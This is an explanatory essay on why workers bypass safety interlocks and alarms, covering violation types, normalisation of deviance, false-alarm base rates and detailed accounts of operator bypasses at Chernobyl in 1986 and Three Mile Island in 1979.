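# Bypassing safety interlocks and alarms under operational pressure: evidence from civilian industries

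## What interlocks, alarms and bypasses are, and why people switch them off

Factories, power stations, vehicles, hospitals and homes contain devices meant to prevent accidents. Some stop a machine or block an action, and others warn a person that something is wrong. People who live and work with these devices sometimes switch them off, usually for reasons that make sense to them at the time.

A familiar example is the household smoke detector that sounds over burnt toast. The cook takes out the battery to stop the noise and does not put it back. *Why Smoke Detectors Don't Fulfill Great Expectations for Saving Lives*, an article in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, described a city that gave detectors to 2,000 residents in 1977, and expressed doubt that such detectors would still be in good order five or ten years later. There were already stories of detectors with missing batteries or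 disconnected wiring. Removing the battery stops the noise at once, but the household loses protection against a fire that will probably not break out this year, so nobody notices the loss.

### The terms

An *interlock* is a device that prevents an action, or stops a machine, unless set conditions hold. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. A *trip* is an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measured value passes a limit, such as a valve closing when the pressure in a vessel rises above a set point. An *alarm* leaves the action to a person, so it protects people only if someone notices it, believes it and responds. A trip fails if someone disconnects it, but an alarm can fail even in perfect working order because people have stopped listening to it.

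A *bypass* is any act that stops a safeguard from working while the equipment keeps running. One form is to *inhibit* a detector, which suppresses its alarm or automatic action but lets it keep sending readings to a panel. This is easy to overlook because the panel still shows a live reading. Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig were inhibited in this way before the blowout of 2010.

An *override* is a bypass that the designer provided for, such as a key switch, a password or an "accept anyway" button. A *defeat* is an unauthorised bypass, such as bridging a switch with wire or unbolting a guard, a practice common enough in German factories for researchers to have surveyed it. The terms overlap because the first depends on how the equipment was designed and the second on whether anyone gave permission. For example, a fitter who turns an override key without the required permit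 has both used an override and defeated the safeguard.

On 4 January 1987, a Conrail freight train and an Amtrak passenger train collided at Chase, Maryland, killing at least 15 people. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, covered the accident in *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988). The Conrail engine had a warning whistle in its cab that essentially duplicated the signal lights there. *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that federal investigators had found tape over the whistle's opening. The Conrail engineer denied applying the tape, but other engineers said that crews sometimes muffled the whistle because it annoyed them.

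Authorised bypasses are an ordinary part of running a plant. To test a trip without shutting everything down, technicians have to disconnect it for a while. In a well-run plant, a supervisor signs a permit with an end time, and someone stands at the gauge with a radio until the trip is back in service. The person at the gauge is a *compensating measure*, a temporary protection while the safeguard is out of action. An authorised bypass can still be unsafe, because the watcher may be called away, the end time may pass unnoticed, or the supervisor who signs may be as anxious about output as the person asking.

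Designers also choose whether to provide an override. A *soft stop* is a safeguard the user can override, and a *hard stop* is one the user cannot override with the controls the designer supplied. A web browser that warns of a suspicious site but offers a "continue" link presents a soft stop, while one that refuses to load the page presents a hard stop. A person with tools and enough reason can still get past most hard stops on a machine. A designer who removes an override should therefore expect that some of its users will defeat the safeguard instead, especially where it blocks work they still have to do.

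### Why people break safety rules

Most people who bypass a safeguard want to get a job done. That is the premise of the HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which HSE still recommends as essential reading. It calls any deliberate departure from a rule or procedure a *violation*, keeps the word apart from *error*, where a person does something unintended or wrongly believes it to be right, and treats sabotage as very rare. HSE sorts violations into three types. The psychologist James Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, uses the same three names, and his examples are the clearer ones:

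- A *routine* violation has become the normal way of working: walkers wear a muddy track across the grass because the landscape architect's path is longer.
- A *situational* violation comes from the conditions of the job: a railway shunter stands between moving wagons, against the rules, because the coupling is too short to connect in any other way.
- An *exceptional* violation happens in rare or novel circumstances: a pipeline inspector trained to stay out of a gas-filled pit jumps in after a colleague who has collapsed.

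The shunters were in a position similar to that of many people who defeat interlocks. British Rail's rule book told them to wait until the wagons had stopped before stepping between them. On some wagons, the shackle was too short to connect except at the moment when the wagons met and the buffers compressed, so a shunter who obeyed the rule could not join them. Some shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers. Reason argues that organisations add a prohibition after each accident, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as a technology matures, but the range of actions the work requires may not.

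He adds that people who are first forced to break a rule often find the forbidden way easier and keep using it. A situational violation then becomes a routine one. In this way, a fitter who bridges an interlock to finish one awkward repair can end up leaving it bridged.

Reason also describes a kind of mental bookkeeping. On one side are the benefits of a violation, among them saved time, less effort and a met deadline. On the other side are injury, damage, punishment and the disapproval of friends. The benefits arrive immediately and nearly every time, while an accident is remote and unlikely. He concludes that heavier penalties are the weaker remedy, and that managers do better to make the compliant way the quick way. Some of the evidence points in that direction. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed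 all the rules, and 80% thought the rules were mainly concerned with pinning blame. On a North Sea platform, researchers tested a model of violating on 182 operators. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variation between them:

- whether a person expected to violate;
- whether a better way of working seemed open to them;
- how skilled and powerful they felt;
- how well someone had planned the work.

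The Dutch survey recorded what railway workers believed about their rules, not how often they broke them. The platform study covers one workforce, and one of its four predictors is the person's own estimate of whether they will commit violations, which makes the prediction partly circular. Neither study measured bypassed safeguards specifically.

The three types are only a sorting aid. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore safety regulator, uses the same three, while HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, from an oil and gas industry group, now lists six. One of the added types is breaking a rule for the real or assumed benefit of the employer. This type fits bypassing well, since the person who bridges the switch rarely profits from the extra output. Safety writers use the term *production pressure* for the pressure to keep work moving that comes from schedule, cost or output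 targets. A manager can apply it without asking anyone to touch an interlock.

### How a departure comes to seem normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. On many earlier flights, engineers had seen erosion of the O-rings, the seals in Challenger's booster rockets, and foam breaking off and striking the vehicle. Each time they judged the anomaly safe to fly with, and each safe return strengthened that judgement, until they came to expect damage that had once been a warning. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA staff normalised a technical anomaly rather than rule-breaking, and were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible for safety.

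Later writers have also applied her phrase to broken rules. In this wider sense, it means that a departure from the rules comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. But the lack of bad outcomes is weak evidence that the departure is safe. Suppose a plant needs a certain trip on one shift in 10,000. If the crew disconnects it and works 1,000 shifts, they have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, which is nearly the same as if the trip were never needed.

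*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a more general account, in which people work within three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from excessive workload, so as they try out different ways of working each day, they drift towards the limit of safe performance. Plants with several layers of protection are especially exposed, because violating one layer has no immediate visible effect. Each person's margin of safety then depends on what others, perhaps in another department, have already done to the remaining layers. On this account, safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue.

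Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from inquiries into disasters, including the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in 1987. This is a real limitation, because an investigator will find cost pressure in almost any company after an accident, and inquiries don't cover the firms that felt the same pressure and kept operating safely. His account is persuasive on why a lost layer of protection goes unnoticed, but it provides much less evidence about how fast organisations drift towards unsafe operation, or how many do.

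### Why false alarms lead people to silence a detector

People can also stop heeding an alarm that has often sounded needlessly. A *nuisance alarm* is one that sounds when no action is needed, and even a working detector can produce one. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a Cranfield University work on air traffic control, separates alarms with no justification from alarms that are correct according to the system's configuration but persist after the controller has dealt with the problem. The second kind still distracts a controller who is trying to concentrate. HSE lists frequent false alarms, and instruments that people perceive as unreliable, among the design features that increase violations.

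Robert Sorkin, who worked on psychological acoustics, titled a 1988 article "Why are people turning off our alarms?" His obituary in Acoustics Today, *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), gives his explanation that designers set alarms to sound at a threshold that produces a high rate of false alarms. Every detector needs a threshold, because smoke from toast and smoke from a burning sofa differ by degree. A lower threshold makes the detector miss fewer fires but sound more often for toast. Parasuraman and Riley, in their 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, named false alarms as a common cause of *disuse*, the neglect of automation that could help. They traced the problem to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs.

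When the base rate of a hazard is low, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe checks, and the hazard is present in 1 check in 10,000. In a million checks there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks are safe, and 1% of them, or 9,999, produce false alarms. The operator hears 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or 1 in 102, are true.

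In general, if the hazard is present in a share *p* of checks, the detector catches a share *h* of hazards, and it sounds falsely in a share *f* of safe checks, then

share of alarms that are true = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, almost every check takes place when there is no hazard, so even a tiny *f* can produce many false alarms. The table compares the first case with one where the hazard is ten times as common and one where the hazard is just as rare but the detector raises a tenth as many false alarms.

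| Per million checks | Hazard in 1 in 10,000, false alarms in 1% | Hazard in 1 in 1,000, false alarms in 1% | Hazard in 1 in 10,000, false alarms in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards present | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 99 | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1 in 102 | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 11 |

When the hazard is more common, the operator hears ten times as many true alarms and nearly the same number of false ones, so there is far more reason to believe the detector even though its error rates are the same. At the original base rate, catching more hazards hardly helps, because even a detector that missed none would give only one true alarm in every 101. For half the alarms to be true, the designer would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 safe checks.

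Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same analysis for cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. The pattern is similar in hospitals. An article in Atlas Obscura cites a 2012 review in which 8 of 1,455 alarms in one intensive therapy unit, about 1 in 182, were associated with potentially life-threatening problems. Some of the other 1,447 may still have needed a nurse's attention, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate in the sense used in the table.

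Someone who hears one alarm a day from the detector in the first column will wait, on average, more than three months for a true one. Until then, every response takes effort and finds nothing. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, call the result the cry-wolf effect, in which operators come to ignore the automated advice. They also cite a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. If that holds, a designer who lowers the threshold as a precaution can make the person and machine together less safe.

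The low rate of true alarms does not make switching the detector off a good decision. When 1 alarm in 102 is true, responding is still worthwhile if the loss from the hazard would be more than 102 times the loss from responding, and for a gas leak or a fire it usually would be. Anyone who disconnects the detector also loses its warning of 99 in every 100 hazards. The rarity of true alarms explains why a sensible person stops believing them, and it suggests that urging people to respond will do little while the ratio stays as it is. Sorkin's work led him to the *likelihood alarm*, which indicates how probable the hazard is instead of only sounding or staying silent.

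### The schedule and the emergency

Two different pressures lead people to bypass safeguards, and accident reports often fail to distinguish them. The first is schedule pressure, when nothing has gone wrong but the safeguard is slowing the work. The person expects no accident, and the bypass may stay in place for months because each day without one seems to justify it. Rasmussen's drift and the normalisation of deviance apply to this kind of bypass, which includes most routine and situational violations.

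In a real or apparent emergency, the operator has only minutes to act, the instruments may contradict each other, and an automatic action may seem likely to make matters worse. Sometimes it will, since designers cannot foresee every combination of faults. A person who overrides a safeguard then may be trying to save the plant, and has had no time to drift into the habit. HSE therefore suggests different remedies for situational and exceptional violations. For situational violations, it suggests better job design, planning and supervision. For exceptional violations, it suggests more training in abnormal situations and less time pressure on staff who have to act in novel ones.

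Nuisance alarms give people under schedule pressure a reason to disconnect the device, because each false trip reduces output. In an emergency, a long run of false alarms gives people a reason to disbelieve a true one. People can also disbelieve an alarm without having heard false ones. HSE describes an operator who ignored a tank's high-level alarms because he believed the tank took about 30 minutes to fill and could not be full so soon. Someone had fitted a wider inlet pipe, so the tank filled faster than he expected and overflowed. HSE classes this as a mistake rather than a violation because the operator thought he was right.

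The timing of a bypass is often better evidence of motive than people's later accounts. If the safeguard was already off before the first sign of trouble, the emergency cannot explain the bypass. A bypass made after that point is harder to interpret, because schedule pressure continues after something goes wrong. HSE's example of an exceptional violation is the 1986 Chernobyl test, where staff should have abandoned the test after power fell dangerously low but kept improvising to protect the test plan.

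## Chernobyl, 1986: reactor protections disabled for a test

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed the Unit 4 reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine while its crew was carrying out an electrical test. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) note *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) introduces INSAG-1, the report that the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote afterwards. In that report, the group gave great weight to the Soviet view that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, in part by disabling protections.

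Six years later, INSAG retracted much of this in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. By then it had received two Soviet reports from 1991, which it printed as annexes. A commission under N.A. Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator, and a working group of experts under A.A. Abagyan wrote the other.

### Why the shutdown rods could add power

Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design in which water boils in tubes running through a stack of graphite. When the reactor's *reactivity* is above zero, the chain reaction grows and power rises. At zero both hold steady, and below zero both fall. Control rods lower reactivity by absorbing neutrons. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so in the reactor's state that night, more steam in the tubes raised reactivity and power, which produced still more steam.

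Xenon-135, a by-product of fission, is another strong absorber. It builds up for some hours after operators lower the power, and they have to pull rods out to compensate. The *operating reactivity margin* is a measure of how much absorbing rod they still have in the core:

margin = (reactivity gained if every rod came out) / (reactivity that one standard rod controls).

A margin of 15 means that the rods in the core absorb as many neutrons as 15 fully inserted rods would. The reactor had 211 rods. The procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 at full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to keep operating, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

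Operators thought the reactivity margin helped keep power even across a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres wide. Nobody had told them that it also determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. INSAG-7 traces the problem to the design of the control rods. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

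The danger grew with the number of rods that started from the top. In calculations that the Shteynberg commission cited, a shutdown at a margin of about 30 removed a great deal of reactivity, while one at about 15 removed much less in the first six seconds. At a margin of 7, a shutdown added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

Physicists had measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design organisation told every plant with such reactors that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit.

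### The test and the night

If a plant loses outside electricity, the reactor's cooling pumps need another source of power until the diesel generators start. The designers had proposed using the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes the aim as giving the diesels more time. The plant should have shown that this worked before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, but had not. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the current did not last long enough, and engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. The 1986 attempt was to take place as Unit 4 shut down for scheduled maintenance.

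The crew began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April. By 03:47 the reactor was producing 1,600 megawatts of heat, half its rated output, and xenon was building up. At 07:10 the computer calculated a margin of 13.2 rods. The procedures required a shutdown, but the reactor kept running. At 14:00 the crew isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid controller in Kiev asked for a postponement at the same hour, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10 with its emergency cooling still isolated.

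At 00:28 on 26 April, with the power at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30 megawatts. The crew withdrew control rods to raise it again. By about 01:00 they had reached only 200 megawatts. The test programme called for 700, but they decided to go ahead with the test. By 01:07 they had all eight main coolant pumps running, two more than usual. Four of these would be powered by the turbine generator as it slowed down. The water entering the core was about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

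Engineers later calculated from data recorded at 01:22:30 that the margin was then 8 rods or slightly less. Nobody in the control room had this figure. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the console and, according to INSAG-7, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

At 01:23:04 the crew shut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. The Shteynberg commission found that no reading in the next 36 seconds required the crew to act. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, alarms came on for excessive power and a fast rise in power. At 01:23:49 another alarm indicated a burst fuel tube. In the log for 01:24, the engineer recorded severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before they reached the bottom. In the commission's reconstruction,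 steam from a few burst tubes was enough to shift the structure above the core, jam the rods and destroy the reactor.

According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chernobyl plant's website, the shutdown signal was the direct trigger. INSAG wrote that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge, but that the rods' effect was probably decisive. Abagyan's group had compared three computer models of the shutdown, which gave peaks of between 3.5 and about 80 times the starting power. None reproduced the alarms that came on three seconds after the button was pressed. INSAG's verdict on the blocked turbine trip, the most heavily criticised bypass, depends on the unsettled question of what started the surge.

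### The protections that were off

Operators on Unit 4 could easily bypass automatic shutdowns and suppress alarms by connecting *jumper wires*, short lengths of wire, across terminals within reach. The plant's procedures allowed this in some circumstances, and the plant had separate written rules for it.

The emergency core cooling system pumps water into the reactor if a cooling pipe breaks. The crew closed its hand-operated valves to keep its water out of the cooling circuit during the test. The approved test programme included this step, and the chief engineer had authorised it. INSAG-1 called the isolation a violation. INSAG-7 later accepted that the rules let the chief engineer permit it, but the Shteynberg commission still counted it as a violation of a different clause in the operating procedures, so the plant's documents evidently conflicted.

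Both bodies agreed that the isolation had no effect on the accident, because the instruments recorded no signal that would have started the system and the surge was over in seconds. INSAG objected to how long the system was out of service. The chief engineer had approved the isolation for a test, and when the grid operator postponed the test, the reactor kept running without the system. INSAG put this at about 11 hours at half power, but the chronology in the annexes shows a little over nine hours at half power and two more at falling or very low power. If the approval had lapsed when the test was postponed, someone would have had to decide again whether to isolate the system.

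**The two-turbine trip** shut the reactor down if both turbines stopped. One turbine was already off, so cutting the steam to the other would have triggered the trip and ended the test as it began. The crew blocked the trip at 00:43:27 (the Abagyan group's table puts this ten seconds later).

There are two explanations of why they did so at that moment, and both could be true. According to the Shteynberg commission, they had just disconnected the second turbine from the grid to measure its vibration, which was part of a different programme. According to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they did it so that they could repeat the test if the first attempt failed.

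The crew needed no special permission to block this trip. The written rules provided for blocking it when a turbine was producing less than 100 megawatts of electricity, and INSAG said that normal procedures required it at such low power. But the power was that low only because the crew had been unable to reach the level in the test plan, so a departure from the plan brought the reactor into a range where the rules called for one fewer protection.

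INSAG-1 had placed the bypass at 01:23:04, just as the test began, and commented, "This trip would have saved the reactor." By 1992 the group thought this was probably wrong. The trip would have dropped the same defective rods into nearly the same core half a minute earlier, and might well have destroyed the reactor then. On the magazine's timeline, the only likely effect of the bypass was to delay the accident by 39 seconds.

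This reasoning depends on the theory about the rods. If their effect was decisive, no protection that worked by dropping them could have helped, but if the slowing pumps contributed more, a shutdown before they slowed might have been more likely to work. The commission suspected that from about 00:30 nobody could have shut the reactor down without damaging the core, but said further studies would have to confirm this.

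Steam separates from water in drums on its way to the turbines, and a low water level there is meant to trip the reactor, shutting it down. INSAG-7 is inconsistent about this trip. In section 3, INSAG wrote that the crew had changed the drum protection as early as 00:36 and had technically broken the procedures. In section 5.2.1, it wrote that disabling the water-level trip would have been allowable but "did not occur".

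According to the commission's annex, the crew changed a *pressure* setting at 00:36 that governed when the turbine would shut off, and the rules left that choice to them. They broke the rules on water *level*, by failing to tighten a protection rather than by removing one. At low power they should have switched from the trip set at −1,100 millimetres on the gauge to the one set at −600 millimetres, but they left the first in force.

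INSAG judged that this made no difference because the lower trip still worked, but that conclusion seems hasty. In the Abagyan group's chronology, the level passed −600 millimetres six times between 00:34 and 01:19, so with the proper setting the reactor should have tripped about 49 minutes before the test. Whether an earlier trip would have prevented the accident or brought it forward depends, again, on the effect of inserting the control rods.

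The designers had considered making the switch automatic but rejected the idea because the water level often dipped past −600 millimetres when the reactor was only reducing power, and an automatic switch would have turned those reductions into complete shutdowns. Instead, they gave the operator a key to turn. The commission considered this typical of a design practice that put keeping the unit running ahead of safety and relied on the operator to compensate.

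The crew did not disable the trips on the reactor's power level and its rate of increase, but those trip signals came three seconds after someone had pressed the emergency shutdown button. In another of its accounts, IChemE says that most of the emergency shutdown systems were disabled, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's findings.

### How the blame moved

The Soviet delegation in Vienna attributed the accident to an "extremely improbable combination" of violations. *Emergency Protection of the Reactor* similarly says that fission continued because the operators had switched off the trips. INSAG's members found the delegation's explanation plausible and did not look for another. They had not heard about the rods because the delegation had not mentioned them.

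On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V.P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific manager, told his director that the design was to blame, not the operators. Later that month, experts from the Ministry of Power listed the faulty control rods first among the causes. In June, a government scientific council nevertheless attributed the accident to staff errors, and the delegation presented that explanation in Vienna. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987.

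INSAG-7 also withdrew two charges unrelated to disabled protections. INSAG-1 had said that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. There was no such rule, although INSAG thought there should have been. INSAG-1 had also blamed an operator for the fall in power to 30 megawatts, but the cause is unknown.

INSAG still concluded that the crew had run the reactor with too small a reactivity margin, and it now considered the consequences more serious than it had in 1986. This breach is the one most likely to have contributed to the accident, but it did not involve a bypass, because the margin had no alarm, trip or display at the operator's desk that the crew could have switched off.

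The commission showed that the written limit gave little protection. If a reactor at full power, with a permitted margin of 26, had automatically cut its output to between 200 and 300 megawatts, the margin could have fallen below 15 about an hour later without anyone breaking a rule. The procedures would then have required an immediate shutdown, which could have set off the same accident.

### What INSAG still held against the operators

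INSAG still criticised the crew for raising almost all the rods to positions from which even properly designed rods could not have reduced the power quickly. It also remarked that both the operators and the people who wrote their procedures seemed to have regarded the disabling of protection "rather lightly", and it pointed to the long hours without emergency cooling.

INSAG most harshly criticized the decision to go ahead at 200 megawatts. It wrote that when the crew could not reach 700 megawatts, they did not stop and think, and changed the test on the spot to suit a reactor in a very different state from the one the plan assumed. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had yet done the studies to test this.

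Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, defended the crew. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, he described the shutdown as normal and the tests as routine, and said the only noteworthy point was that xenon had reduced the margin. He told INSAG that the control system had not been working properly when the power fell.

Some of his argument is fair. The margin of 13.2 on the morning of 25 April was below the limit, but the computer program omitted 12 automatic rods from its calculation, so the true figure may have been higher. The commission still assumed that the crew had knowingly broken the rule that morning. The omission does not excuse the margin of 8 or less the following night, although the crew did not know that figure.

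In a later reply in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov disputed INSAG's statement that conditions before the test had brought boiling to the bottom of the core. He argued that greater water flow raises the pressure at the core's inlet, which raises the boiling point and makes boiling start higher up. The commission partly supports him. It found that no document forbade running all eight pumps, though the flow through some exceeded the limit, and that the extra pumps had, if anything, held back the surge.

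Others wrote to INSAG that the test at 200 megawatts was acceptable because the normal procedures did not forbid it. The commission agreed that nobody could blame the staff for operating at that power. INSAG replied that a test procedure is itself binding, and that if staff cannot follow it, they should stop the test until someone has reviewed the change.

INSAG's argument is stronger. The commission found no calculations of how steam affected the reactor's power below half output, so the lack of a rule against operating below that level was not evidence that it was safe. But this also limits how much the crew can be blamed, since the designers had not told them that low power was dangerous.

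### How far the schedule explains it

The first evidence for schedule pressure is that the grid's need for electricity kept Unit 4 running through the afternoon and evening. According to Dyatlov's article, the delay occurred because another power plant was late starting up and the dispatcher would not allow a further power reduction until 23:00.

During these hours the margin recovered from 16.8 at 15:20 to 26 by 23:10, because xenon decays and burns away once the power has been steady for long enough. The margin fell to a dangerous level only after the power reductions of that night, so the figures do not support the conclusion that the earlier hours filled the reactor with xenon and made the later trouble unavoidable.

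Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, gave more direct evidence at the Vienna meeting. He said the operators felt extreme pressure to finish that night because they would otherwise have to wait a year for another chance. The dates make this believable, since the test depended on a maintenance shutdown and earlier attempts had not succeeded. But Legasov was describing the operators' state of mind second-hand, and he represented a delegation whose explanation of the accident relied on their conduct.

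The Shteynberg commission blamed the bonuses and penalties at Soviet nuclear plants, which it said encouraged staff to put planned output before safety. It also wrote that the crew had a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal at all costs. This is a judgement about the whole system, and the commission did not present it as testimony from the people on shift.

Haste that night cannot explain why the crew isolated the emergency cooling, because they did so more than ten hours before the power collapsed, on the instructions of a written programme. At Three Mile Island in 1979, by contrast, operators cut back emergency cooling in the middle of an accident. According to IChemE, the Chernobyl plant had sent its plans to the regulator in January 1986 and had taken the lack of a reply as approval. The crew blocked the turbine trip after the collapse, but they were following a standing rule,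 so haste is not needed to explain that bypass.

Operational pressure could account for the decision to carry on at 200 megawatts. By then the crew had waited through a long delay, the unit was about to shut down for maintenance, and abandoning the test would have meant another year without a result. HSE's term "exceptional violation" suits this decision but not the planned bypasses, which were closer to ordinary practice.

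### Two keys in place of a wire

After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the reactors and the rules for running them. An appendix to INSAG-7 lists the changes, based largely on what Soviet informants reported. A new operating limit prohibited bypassing the emergency protection system while the reactor was at power, and the bypass required two keys.

INSAG did not describe who would hold the keys. If two people do, an operator who wants to bypass a trip has to persuade a colleague first, which is much harder than fitting a jumper wire. But this only restrains people who act alone, and at Chernobyl nobody did. The chief engineer had approved the isolation of the emergency cooling, the written rules provided for blocking the turbine trip, and, as the commission stressed, a whole shift took part in the test. Two key holders would probably have agreed to the bypasses that night. The ban on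 bypassing protections while the reactor is at power is the stronger measure, because colleagues cannot lift it by agreeing with each other.

The ban on blocking reactor trips would have been of doubtful value with the old control rods, because a trip would still have dropped them into the same unstable core. The ban makes sense only together with the engineering changes. Engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added 24 fast-acting rods that take effect in less than 2.5 seconds. The control room received a numerical display of the reactivity margin, and the rules set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

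INSAG believed that isolating the emergency cooling had not affected the accident, but still treated it as a sign of a poor safety culture, a term it had coined in INSAG-1. This is reasonable, because nobody could have known on the afternoon of 25 April that emergency cooling would not help in the coming accident. The crew ran the reactor for hours without its protection against a broken pipe, and an investigator who looked only for causes would leave that out of the report because no pipe broke. It is also a mistake to assume that a safeguard found switched off after an accident must have caused it. INSAG made that mistake in 1986 when it wrote that the blocked trip would have saved the reactor.

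## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back emergency cooling

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The emergency cooling came on automatically. Within about five minutes of the first fault, the operators had turned most of it off because they believed the reactor had too much water.

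The designers had given the operators manual control of the emergency pumps, so cutting back the cooling was an override rather than a defeat. The operators cut it back during an accident they had not recognised. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), describes in detail what the crew saw and did.

### Why the gauge rose while the reactor lost water

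In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water heats a second circuit, where steam forms and drives the turbine. A tank connected to the first circuit, called the *pressuriser*, normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top, and operators control the pressure by heating or cooling that steam. At Three Mile Island, they also relied on the water level in the tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held, because no instrument measured the level in the core directly.

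At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. Heat built up in the first circuit and the pressure rose. Three seconds later, the relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically five seconds after that. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it showed only that the power holding the valve open was off.

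A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered *high-pressure injection*, the emergency system that forces water into the first circuit. Two pumps began delivering about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

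He was watching the pressuriser level, which was rising quickly. In most leaks, the pressure and the level fall together. This leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water from the rest of the circuit moved up into the tank towards the opening. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam took up space there and pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed the water level in the tank, but this no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor. The operators responded by draining more water out.

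The Kemeny Commission estimated that the system lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what it held. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. The two injection pumps could have replaced three times that amount at their initial flow, but less than a third of it at the reduced flow.

### Why cutting the flow looked safe

The operators had been trained not to let the system "go solid", that is, to let water fill the pressuriser completely. Water hardly compresses, so without the steam cushion a small change in temperature or flow can cause a large change in pressure, which may damage the pipes. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the rapid rise in level had led him to believe the injection was excessive and the system would soon be solid.

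Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, trained operators on a simulator that it had never programmed to show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. The plant's written procedure for a loss of coolant listed a falling pressuriser level among the signs. The Kemeny Commission found the relevant procedures so confusing that operators could read them as supporting what the crew did.

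The temperature of the pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve could have alerted the crew to the leak. It was 285°F (141°C) at one point, and one procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the crew knew that a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe normally ran hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings around 200 degrees before the accident, so he dismissed the new ones. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, since the plant had run with a small leak without harm.

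More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms later fell more than two and a half hours behind. Craig Faust, another operator, told the Kemeny Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was giving them no useful information. Most of the alarms were genuine, since a great deal had gone wrong, but with so many at once the crew had little reason to attend to any particular one.

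The crew also had to deal with a second fault. After the main feed pumps stopped, emergency pumps should have supplied the secondary circuit, but someone had left two valves in their pipes closed, probably after a test two days before. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves. The Kemeny Commission thought the valves added to the confusion but had little effect on the outcome.

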